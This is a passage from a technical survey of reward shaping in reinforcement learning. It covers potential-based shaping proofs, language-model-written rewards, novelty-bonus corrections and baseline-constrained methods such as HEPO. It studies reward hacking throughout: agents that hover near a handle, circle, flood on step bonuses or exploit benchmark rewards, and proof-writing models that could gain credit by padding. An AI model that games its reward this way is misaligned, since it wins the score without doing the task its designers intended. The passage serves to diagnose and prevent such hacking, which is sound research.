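A heuristic is unhackable on the set of all policies only if H is a multiple of J plus a constant. Unlike a bonus for closeness to the handle, potential-based shaping meets this condition, because its discounted sum is the same for every policy, as the next section explains.

Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any such set, every reward can be paired with another reward so that the pair is unhackable, and the second reward ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line. In that case, any other reward that doesn't give all the policies the same return ranks them in either the same order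 or the reverse order. The corrected theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer's heuristic may not be one.

The smallest useful set of policies contains only the trained policy and a baseline, as in one of the proofs in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). If the trained policy has the higher training return, the training and task rewards are unhackable on this set exactly when the trained policy's task return is at least as high as the baseline's. For these two policies, ruling out hacking is therefore the same as guaranteeing policy improvement.

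A hackable heuristic won't necessarily lead to hacking. A heuristic can meet the definition because of tiny differences, or because of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and later work proposes one based on correlation instead. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Designers therefore need to check the policies that training produces as well as the formula.

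### From trial and error to rewards written by language models

Most designers have found their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight publications whose authors described their design process.

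Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward to train the best agent they could in a small grid world. The agent had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert intended. Experts tended to score how good each state and action was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds the scores up over time. The hovering bonus has the same problem, because 0.1 looks reasonable for being near the handle rather than far away, but it adds up over a whole episode.

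The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they used. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by the task performance they produced. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A heuristic that passes every check with one setup may therefore fail with another.

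Language models now write many rewards, and Wang and colleagues studied how these go wrong. They used 13 tasks, made up of nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, and trained every policy with PPO. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards. Two failures recurred:

- In reward flooding, small payments at every step drowned out the task reward. One reward for the 8×8 version of DoorKey paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Even if it turns on every second step, walking like this is worth about 1.0 over a long episode at γ = 0.99, while a task reward of 1 that arrives at step 50 is worth 0.61.
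- In semantic errors, the code misread the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions, so that it rewarded the wrong action.

Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer.

To repair these failures, Wang and colleagues used a loop in which the model writes a reward and PPO trains on it for a trial of 500 episodes in the grid worlds. If the success rate is at least 95%, the loop stops. Otherwise, a program checks for warning signs. An average training reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing. If both are below 0.1, the heuristic may be too weak. The model then rewrites the reward using its old code, the results and any warnings. After at most three rounds, a full run of 3,000 episodes begins.

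In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first reward paid 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and the trial success rate was 29%. The model replaced this payment with a bonus for reaching new ground, and the rate rose to 67%. After further revisions, the full run reached 99%. Average success rates over ten runs on five of the grid worlds were:

| Task | No heuristic | Single attempt | After the loop | Written by hand |
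|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, where PPO already succeeded fairly often without help, every heuristic lowered the average.

The loop's diagnosis of each reward explains only part of its gains on the first three tasks, because the loop also gave the model a standing list of common failures, which the single attempt lacked. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings, success on KeyCorridor fell to 11.5%. Restoring the list alone brought it back to 70.7%. They then gave the single attempt the same list and a full description of the environment's interface, and tested three language models on two tasks. The loop still had the higher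 average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The automatic warnings were sometimes false. In a test with only three runs, switching off the warning about bonuses without success raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On two locomotion tasks, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning every round, so the model kept removing useful terms. The list of known failures is therefore better supported than the automatic warnings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also gives reason for caution about elaborate loops. Only four of the 30 design choices it tested clearly helped, and one of them was judging candidate rewards by task success.

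### A checking procedure

Before any training, the designer can calculate what an agent could earn from each term by repeating a loop, standing still or ending the episode early, and compare each figure with the return for doing the task. These calculations should use the same discount factor and time limit as training.

During training, the designer should log J and H separately, and each term of H on its own, because the combined return can keep rising while the task return falls. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which both returns rise at first, then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps climbing. The point where J starts to fall while H keeps rising shows which saved policies to compare, and the term of H that rises fastest after that point is the first to check. The designer needs enough test episodes to measure J reliably, since with only 100 per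 policy even a sizeable fall can be due to chance.

If J stays at zero while H rises, the curves can't show whether the arm is approaching its first success or has settled into hovering. Recordings of the policy usually show which is happening. A low success rate is normal early in training, which is one reason a fixed alarm threshold can raise false alarms.

The next step is to retrain with one term removed at a time, using several runs for each version. If J rises without a term, the term was misleading the policy. If J stays the same, the designer can drop the term, which leaves the policy less to exploit. For a heuristic with eight terms, five runs per version makes 45 runs, including five with the full heuristic. This test can expose the human-gait bonus, which the curves of J and H would not show. However, terms that balance each other should be removed together. If a heuristic rewards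 approaching the goal and penalises moving away, removing only the penalty recreates the bicycle problem.

The remaining terms should then be rescaled, for example to a tenth and ten times their size. If J collapses at either size, the chosen weight may be close to the limit of the range that works. Rewards carried over poorly between settings in the experiments of Booth and colleagues, so it makes sense to repeat the main checks after any change to the algorithm or discount factor.

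Watching recordings is essential, but it doesn't always show whether a policy has completed its task. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched recordings and rated whether each policy had done so. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help with personal care, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, which uses a simulated humanoid. Success on the last two depends on things that are hard to judge by eye, such as contact force or forward speed, so a recording is more useful when shown with those measurements.

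### When the task reward itself can be gamed

All these checks, and every guarantee in the sections that follow, rely on J being the correct measure of success. If the task reward can be exploited, a policy can beat its baseline on J and still be worse than the baseline at what the designer wanted. The task reward therefore needs the same checks as the heuristic.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents such a case in HumanoidBench, using the benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling to measure success. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the rewards were at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies. In an Assistax task, a robot meant to scratch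 a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. If that robot's policy were the baseline, a new policy could satisfy J(π_new) ≥ J(π_baseline) and press just as hard.

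## Adding the heuristic without changing the best policy

If the task reward measures success correctly, a designer can add hints in a form that never changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping gives each state a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the cabinet, Φ could be the closeness score (1/(1 + d²))². At γ = 0.99, moving the hand from distance 1 to 0.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.64 − 0.25 ≈ 0.38, and moving it back gives about −0.39. The heuristic's penalty on large movements can't go into Φ, because Φ depends only on the state and the penalty also depends on the action.

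### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however poor the scores are. The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory of T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and the same happens at every later state, so only the two ends remain. If Φ is bounded and γ < 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Writing J_F for the return with shaping included, we get

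J_F(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The last term depends on where episodes start but not on the policy. For any two policies with the same start distribution, therefore,

J_F(π′) − J_F(π) = J(π′) − J(π)

This is stronger than policy invariance, since it preserves the ranking of all policies and the exact gaps between their returns. In the cabinet task, the opener had a task return of 0.61 and the hoverer had 0. If both start at distance 1, shaping lowers both returns by 0.25, to 0.36 and −0.25, so the gap is still 0.61. Under the plain heuristic reward, the hoverer's return was about 60 higher than the opener's.

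The result also means that any method guaranteed not to lower the shaped return is guaranteed not to lower the task return, though shaping doesn't provide such a guarantee by itself. The result holds for any weight λ, because λF is the shaping reward for the potential λΦ.

The start distribution matters when a designer compares shaped returns. Suppose training episodes begin with the hand at distance 0.5 and test episodes at distance 1. The average starting potential falls from 0.64 to 0.25, so the shaped return of a policy whose task return is the same in both settings rises by 0.39. Logging the task return J separately keeps the designer from mistaking this rise for better performance.

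### Why repeating a loop gains nothing

The bicycle agent could profit from circling because riding away from the goal cost nothing. With a potential, riding away costs about as much as riding toward the goal earns. A loop of k steps that starts and ends in state s has a discounted total of

γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s)

If a loop starts and ends in a state with nonzero potential, its discounted shaping rewards sum to exactly zero only when γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, a 20-step loop from a state with potential 2 loses about 0.36.

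If the potential is negative, the loop has a positive total, but the agent still gains nothing by repeating it. Suppose Φ is −10 while the hand rests on the handle and 0 once the drawer is open. Resting there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. A hovering bonus of this size made it better never to open the drawer, but here opening the drawer earns the same 10 at once, plus the task reward. Bahrpeyma corrects the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. The theorem shows only that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. The earlier check, which adds up the heuristic reward around a loop, therefore gives false alarms when potentials are negative.

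The shaping term must also use the same γ as the learner. Suppose a programmer leaves it out and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 2 at the handle and 0 elsewhere, while the learner discounts at 0.99. The hoverer earns 2 on reaching the handle at step 20, which is worth 1.64 after discounting. The opener earns the same 1.64, then collects 1 and loses 2 when the drawer opens at step 50, for a discounted total of 1.03, so hovering is now the better policy. HuRL has this mismatch by design. The ranking of policies in its reshaped task is the same as if the reward were r + γh(s′) − h(s) and the discount were mγ, and the difference between γ and mγ causes HuRL's bias.

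### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, only potential-based shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies for every possible environment and task reward.

For example, suppose two corridors of equal length connect the same two rooms, and a heuristic adds a reward of 0.1 for taking the left one. No potential can produce this bonus, because the total shaping reward between two rooms depends only on the rooms and the number of steps. The heuristic reverses the best choice if the task reward is 0.05 higher for the right corridor, but not if it is 0.2 higher.

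A heuristic in another form can therefore be safe for a particular task, but the designer needs to know something about the task to show that it is. For example, a small enough bonus can't change which policy is best if the best policy's return is higher than every other policy's by a wide margin.

When the heuristic scores actions, the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the learner adds the score Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action, as Forbes and colleagues explain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as another valid form, but this reward changes the value of each action by −Φ(s, a), which can reorder the actions. For example, if pulling is worth 0.8 and has potential 1, and pushing is worth 0 and has potential 0, the shaped values are −0.2 and 0, so pushing looks better.

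### The end of the episode

The proof assumes an infinite trajectory, but most training episodes end. When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the policy can influence it by affecting when the episode ends and in which state.

Suppose an agent is one step from two exits, with γ = 0.9. Exit A pays 1 and has potential 0. Exit B pays 0 and has potential 2. If the starting state has potential 0, the shaped returns are

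A: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

B: 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The agent now prefers the exit that gives no reward. Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode solves the problem. The shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the return for exit B goes back to 0.

This case doesn't contradict the original theorem. If the agent stayed at exit B forever, it would receive 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at each further step, and the discounted total of these penalties is −1.8, which cancels the false gain. Ordinary software ends the episode before the penalties apply.

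Giving every exit the same nonzero potential isn't enough when episodes vary in length, because finishing sooner makes the final term γᴺΦ larger. The movement task with a penalty of 0.1 per step had this flaw. At γ = 0.99, that penalty equals the shaping reward for a potential of 10 everywhere, and crashing immediately avoided most of it. If the potential were correctly set to zero at the end of the episode, the last step would have a shaping reward of −10. The discounted shaping rewards would then total −10 for every policy, so crashing would have no advantage.

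This condition is easy to overlook when testing code. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* checks the theorem numerically on a three-state task with γ = 0.9, where going forward twice earns 0.9 and staying put forever earns −1. With a potential of 1 in every state, the shaped value of going forward is 0.71, which equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, so the final state must have kept its potential of 1. Going forward is still the best policy, but its lead over staying put has grown from 1.9 to 2.71. A final potential below about −2.35 would have made staying put better under the shaped reward.

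### What shaping does to a policy gradient

The theorem compares finished policies. To see what shaping does during training, take a policy gradient method that uses the full discounted return Gₜ from step t onward in place of the advantage estimate Âₜ. By the same cancellation, shaping changes Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). On average, the extra term has no effect on the gradient:

E[∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) · Φ(s)] = Φ(s) · ∇_θ Σₐ π_θ(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇_θ 1 = 0

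This works because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever θ is. Textbooks call a quantity used this way a state-dependent baseline, which is unrelated to a baseline policy. A shorter argument is that J_F and J differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient.

Shaping can still change the noise in the gradient estimate. In the pull-and-twist example, where each action has probability 0.5, the expected gradient is 0.15 for every Φ. The variance of a single-attempt estimate is about 0.10 with Φ = 0, 0.04 with Φ = 0.5, and 5.1 with Φ = 5. Compared with Φ = 0, setting Φ = 0.5 cuts the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 2.6, while Φ = 5 multiplies it by about 50.

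In the chain of 20 right moves, a plain bonus of 1/20 per right move raised the expected gradient for the first move from 0.0000005 to 0.025. If the same hint is instead given as a potential of k/20 after k right moves, without discounting, each right move still earns 1/20, but a wrong move ends the episode at potential zero and takes back everything the arm has earned. With full returns, the expected gradient is again 0.0000005. Shaping also has no effect in language-model training that compares the total rewards of several attempts at one problem. All the attempts start from the same state, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each, and subtracting the group average removes it.

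PPO usually behaves differently because it bootstraps, which means that it uses a value estimate V in place of some of the later rewards. With shaping, the one-step error becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

This is exactly the error that the learner would compute without shaping if it added Φ to its value estimate. How far this affects the policy depends on κ, which sets the weight on later errors. Suppose V starts at zero everywhere. For the first move of the chain, the expected gradient is then:

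| κ | Expected gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125 |
| 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 0.0000005 |

At κ = 0.95, a typical setting, the hint is weaker than at κ = 0 but still raises the gradient several thousand times.

The effect is temporary. As the value network trains on shaped rewards, it approaches V_π − Φ. Adding Φ to this gives V_π, which is what the network would have learned without shaping. So before the value network gets close to V_π − Φ, the policy has to reach the goal often enough for the task reward to drive learning. Otherwise, the gradient falls back to nearly zero.

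Shaping therefore helps most when the learner relies heavily on value estimates that are still poor and Φ is a better estimate. It changes nothing on average when the learner uses full returns, and little once the value estimates are accurate. According to Forbes and colleagues, Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value function V* as the potential, and found that it sped up learning in a grid world. With this choice, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and all worse actions have negative values, so the learner only has to look one step ahead.

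### Initial values and the effect of a constant

Wiewiora found the corresponding result for tables in 2003. Take two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with every action value at 0. The other receives only the task reward and starts with every action value in state s at Φ(s). After the same experience, the errors that drive their updates are equal:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

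The learners' tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners pick the action with the highest value, with or without occasional random choices, they behave identically. Bahrpeyma warns against extending this equivalence freely to neural networks. The algebra still holds if the designer adds Φ to the network's output as a fixed term, but not if the designer only pretrains the network to approximate Φ, because each later update changes the estimates for many states at once.

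Adding the same number to every potential except the final state's, which stays at zero, shifts all shaped returns equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such a shift can still improve learning, including in deep reinforcement learning. They attribute the effect to a mismatch between the rewards and the initial action values, and use both to choose the shift.

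For example, suppose the hand moves slightly closer to the handle and the potential rises from 0.8 to 0.805. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.8 ≈ −0.003. Standing still would earn −0.008, so moving is better, but a learner that values untested actions at 0 will rank the move below them. Subtracting 0.8 from the potential changes the reward for the same move to about +0.005. With this γ, a step toward the goal earns a positive reward only if it raises a positive potential by more than about 1%, which small robot movements often don't do. Müller and Kudenko describe this as a limitation of continuous potentials. It may be one reason potential-based shaping scores poorly in robot benchmarks.

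### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve Φ as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation survives if each step uses the potential in force at departure and the one in force at arrival:

Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

When the potential changes over time, the arrival term of each step still cancels the departure term of the next, so the shaping rewards total −Φ₀(s₀). The potentials must stay within fixed bounds and must still be zero at the end of each episode. Forbes and colleagues note that changing potentials, unlike fixed ones, can't be replaced by a choice of initial values.

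It is easy to evaluate a changing potential at the wrong time. Suppose the potential of a state rises from 0.2 to 0.6 just as the agent arrives. If the code adds the old potential on arrival and subtracts the new one on departure, the agent loses about 0.4 in reward because of the update. Algorithms that reuse stored experience have a similar problem. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the code updates only the arrival potential of a stored step, the theorem no longer applies. If it recomputes both potentials with the current Φ, the theorem for fixed potentials applies to each version of Φ, but the value network's training targets change whenever Φ does.

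Bahrpeyma adds a caveat for potentials that depend on the learner's own value estimates, as in the bootstrapped shaping of Adamczyk and colleagues. The theorem then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state, so it doesn't automatically guarantee that the best policy stays the same in the original task.

The method in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* has a timing error of this kind. A language model divides a task into subgoals and scores progress toward the current subgoal g, and the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). When the agent completes a subgoal, the next step subtracts the new subgoal's score instead of the old one's, so the terms don't cancel. With γ = 0.99, if the finished subgoal scores 1 and the new one scores 0.1, the agent keeps 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, nearly as much as a task reward of 1. It can therefore gain reward by completing subgoals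 that don't lead to the goal. The paper's proof of invariance assumes that the sum telescopes, which is true only while the subgoal stays the same. Scoring s′ with the next subgoal would fix the formula.

### Turning novelty bonuses into potentials

Novelty bonuses depend on where the agent has been, so a score on the current state can't represent them. Forbes and colleagues solve this with potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, which then subtracts them all. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the episode has N steps, the last step pays

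−Σₙ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺFₙ

where the sum runs over all the earlier steps. The powers of γ are negative, so each deduction is larger than the bonus it cancels, which makes up for the delay. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. At γ = 0.99, the third step pays −0.203, and the discounted total is zero.

The proof requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on later actions. Most novelty bonuses qualify. The main exception is empowerment, which rewards states according to what the agent could do next. When both conditions hold, the total bonus still to come at any step depends only on past bonuses. With full returns, PBIM therefore also acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

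In long episodes, the final deduction can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on each of 639 steps leads to a deduction of about 6,100 on the 640th. The agent may also learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though they include the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore propose a normalised version that first subtracts the running average from each bonus, so the expected deduction is about zero.

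Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as every bonus is subtracted exactly once, with the same adjustment for delay, and never before the agent receives it. One simple schedule subtracts each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. PBIM is the extreme case in which all the bonuses are subtracted at the end. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can reproduce every potential-based shaping reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies.

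They tested these methods with PPO on the 8×8 version of DoorKey, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The bonus was 0.025 divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode, with γ = 0.995. Waiting one step costs at most 0.005 of the goal reward, while the fourth visit to a position still earns 0.006, so the plain bonus makes it worthwhile to linger. The results after 10 million training steps were:

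| Reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, 10-step delay, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, 1-step delay, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

All four versions of PBIM and GRM in the table leave the optimal policies unchanged, but one never learned the task and another converged to episodes about 14 steps longer than GRM's. At γ = 0.99, normalised PBIM also converged more slowly than the plain bonus. The results appear to come from one training run per method, with 16 parallel environments, so the convergence times are less reliable than the large differences in episode length.

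Bahrpeyma also describes ADOPS, a later method from the same group that doesn't require episodes to end. ADOPS uses the learner's value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires much exploration, ADOPS kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, which a designer can't verify in advance.

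### Potentials from current AI models

Müller and Kudenko (2026) show in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that a vision-language model can supply the scores. Their method gives the model two images of the scene and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these answers, and the method scales it to between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1 and final states have potential zero, so the shaped reward for reaching the goal can't be negative.

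The answers were often wrong. On four Meta-World tasks, accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 59.4%, and always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. The model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, a different model was right 60.4% to 75.3% of the time. Shaping still improved on the task reward alone in all seven tasks, over five runs per task, though only slightly in the two where accuracy was below chance. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning on three tasks.

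In a separate test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program of fixed accuracy and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. Runs with every label reversed started slowly but still finished ahead of runs that used only the task reward, so some of the benefit may come from extra exploration rather than the hints.

Müller and Kudenko cite the invariance result for changing potentials, but their method recomputes all stored shaping rewards with the latest potential, so the theorem for fixed potentials applies to each version separately. Because episodes end at a time limit, the code must either set the potential to zero there or let the value estimate continue beyond the limit as if the episode hadn't ended.

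*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) is less closely related to the theorem. Kim and Yun train language models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. If a proof fails, they give the steps before the first error one score and the rest another. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark but was nearly unchanged on ProofNet (19.1% before, 19.0% after).

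Kim and Yun interpret this as a discrete approximation of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that someone could complete the proof from that point, but the invariance theorem doesn't cover the approximation. Under true shaping without discounting, a valid but useless step would earn nothing, because it leaves that probability unchanged. In their method, such a step earns positive credit in a failed proof whenever the score for valid steps is above the group's average success rate, so the model could gain by padding its proofs with such steps.

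*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials to assign credit within failed attempts by language-model agents. When an agent fails a long task, a reward based on the outcome treats its useful and harmful actions alike. PGPO collects several attempts at the same task and groups the moments when the agent saw exactly the same text. Each group's potential is the average discounted outcome that followed. An action that leads from a group with potential 0.4 to one with potential 0.75 has a potential difference of 0.35, even if the attempt later failed.

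PGPO then standardises these differences within each group and adds them to the ordinary advantages, with less weight on tasks that the agent already solves often. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 75.0% of tasks, compared with 71.5% for the best competing method. On household tasks in ALFWorld, it reached 93.0% on familiar task settings, compared with 92.8%, but 88.7% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 90.2%. Without the weighting, success on the familiar settings fell to 87.6%, below the 89.7% that the ordinary step-level advantages achieved alone.

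Zheng and colleagues state that PGPO doesn't have the policy invariance of potential-based shaping. It adds each potential difference to the advantage of a single action, so later differences never cancel it. This would do no harm if the potentials were the policy's true values, because without discounting or intermediate rewards the difference would on average equal the action's advantage. But PGPO estimates the potentials from a handful of attempts, and the same text can appear in situations with different expected returns. The resulting errors can push the policy toward worse actions.

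## Requiring the policy to beat a baseline during training

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but training may never reach it. Several methods therefore aim to improve on a baseline policy. They constrain the trained policy to perform at least as well as the baseline, and they weight the heuristic reward according to any shortfall.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to set

The simpler approach is to choose λ in advance and maximise J(π) + λH(π). In the cabinet task, this objective favours opening the drawer over hovering only if λ is below about 0.01. Ignoring the movement penalty, the limit is 1 − γ, so a λ that works at one discount factor can fail at a higher one. At γ = 0.999, for example, the limit is 0.001. If λ is too low, the learner still has the original problem of a rare reward.

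The best weight can also change during training. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studies novelty bonuses, which help an agent find the task reward but can distract it afterwards. In a small navigation task, the paper's method gradually reduced the relative weight of the task reward for about 500,000 frames, then raised it after about a million, once the agent had found the goal. The paper also tested several fixed weights on a handful of Atari games, and none helped consistently. Testing five fixed weights with five runs each takes 25 training runs, and the chosen weight still can't change during training.

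Bilevel methods learn the weight instead. An inner problem trains the policy on the weighted reward, and an outer problem adjusts the weight so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) learns a separate weight for each state and action, so a bonus for closeness could apply while the hand approaches the handle and stop once it arrives. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the shaped reward's parameters by the policy's validation score, to find policies that generalise beyond their training environments. If the policy takes one gradient step of size η on J + λH, the derivative of its new task return with respect to λ is η times the dot product of ∇J (after the step) and ∇H (before it). The weight therefore rises when the heuristic pushes the policy in a direction that also improves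 the task return. The main difficulty is that when the task reward is too rare to give a useful ∇J, the outer problem has almost no information for adjusting the weight. These objectives also don't compare the policy with a baseline, so they don't guarantee that it will beat one.

### Choosing the baseline

Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), developed by Chen and colleagues, starts from the strictest possible requirement, that the policy earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task. The heuristic can then only decide between equally good policies. Because the best possible return is not known in advance, EIPO trains a task-only policy π_J alongside the main policy π and requires J(π) ≥ J(π_J). If π_J is optimal, so is any policy that meets the constraint. If the task reward is so rare that π_J never earns any, every policy meets the constraint.

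Heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), the method of Lee and colleagues, requires J(π) ≥ J(π_H) instead. When the heuristic is good, π_H earns more task reward than π_J, so this constraint is stricter. When the heuristic is bad, J(π_H) can be as low as zero, as it is for the hoverer. A designer who doesn't know which baseline will be stronger could impose both constraints, but would then have to train three policies.

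A teacher can take the place of the heuristic. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) trains a student policy on task reward plus an imitation reward for choosing actions that the teacher is likely to choose. Like EIPO, it uses a task-only policy as the baseline, rather than the teacher, because the teacher's advice may be bad for the student even if the teacher itself performs perfectly.

Their Tiger Door example shows how this can happen. A maze contains a goal and a trap, which swap places at random between episodes. The teacher can see which is which, but the student has to go to a button first to find out. The teacher never visits the button, so a student that copies the teacher has to guess at the last junction and reaches the goal only half the time. A requirement that the student match the teacher could also be impossible to meet. If the teacher reaches the goal in 10 steps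 and the student needs 16 because of the detour, their best returns at γ = 0.99 are 0.90 and 0.85, so no amount of training would satisfy the constraint.

The baseline can also be a controller already in service. Its task return doesn't change during training, so the designer can measure it beforehand and require J(π) ≥ b, where b is the measured return, without training a second policy. With 10,000 test episodes and a success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point. This constraint also compares the new policy with the current one, which is usually the comparison that matters for deployment. The designer must test the controller with the same observations, start states and time limits as the learned policy, or the constraint may be unfair or impossible to satisfy.

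### Deriving HEPO

HEPO solves the problem

max over π of J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a return and have no direct way to handle a constraint on the whole policy. HEPO therefore adds the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier α ≥ 0:

L(π, α) = J(π) + H(π) + α(J(π) − J(π_H))

It then looks for the α that minimises the maximum of L over policies. If J(π) is below J(π_H), the last term is negative and penalises the policy more as α grows. If J(π) is above J(π_H), L is lowest at α = 0, which leaves the original objective J + H.

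For a fixed α, we can collect the terms in J(π):

L(π, α) = (1 + α)J(π) + H(π) − αJ(π_H)

The baseline term doesn't depend on π, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The rest is the return for an ordinary reward of

(1 + α)r(s, a) + h(s, a)

at every step, which PPO or any other standard algorithm can maximise. Dividing this reward by 1 + α doesn't change the best policy either, so HEPO is equivalent to maximising J + λH with λ = 1/(1 + α). At α = 0 the heuristic has weight 1, at α = 1 it has weight 0.5, and at α = 9 it has weight 0.1. The weight can fall below 1 but never rise above it, so the designer still has to give the heuristic a sensible scale. TGRL has the same structure. The starting weight on imitation, divided by 1 + α, is the current weight, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that the starting weight is an upper bound.

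The derivative of L with respect to α is J(π) − J(π_H), the amount by which the policy beats the baseline. Gradient descent with step size η therefore gives

α ← max(0, α − η(J(π) − J(π_H)))

α rises when π does worse than the baseline, which gives the task reward more weight, and falls when π does better, which restores weight to the heuristic.

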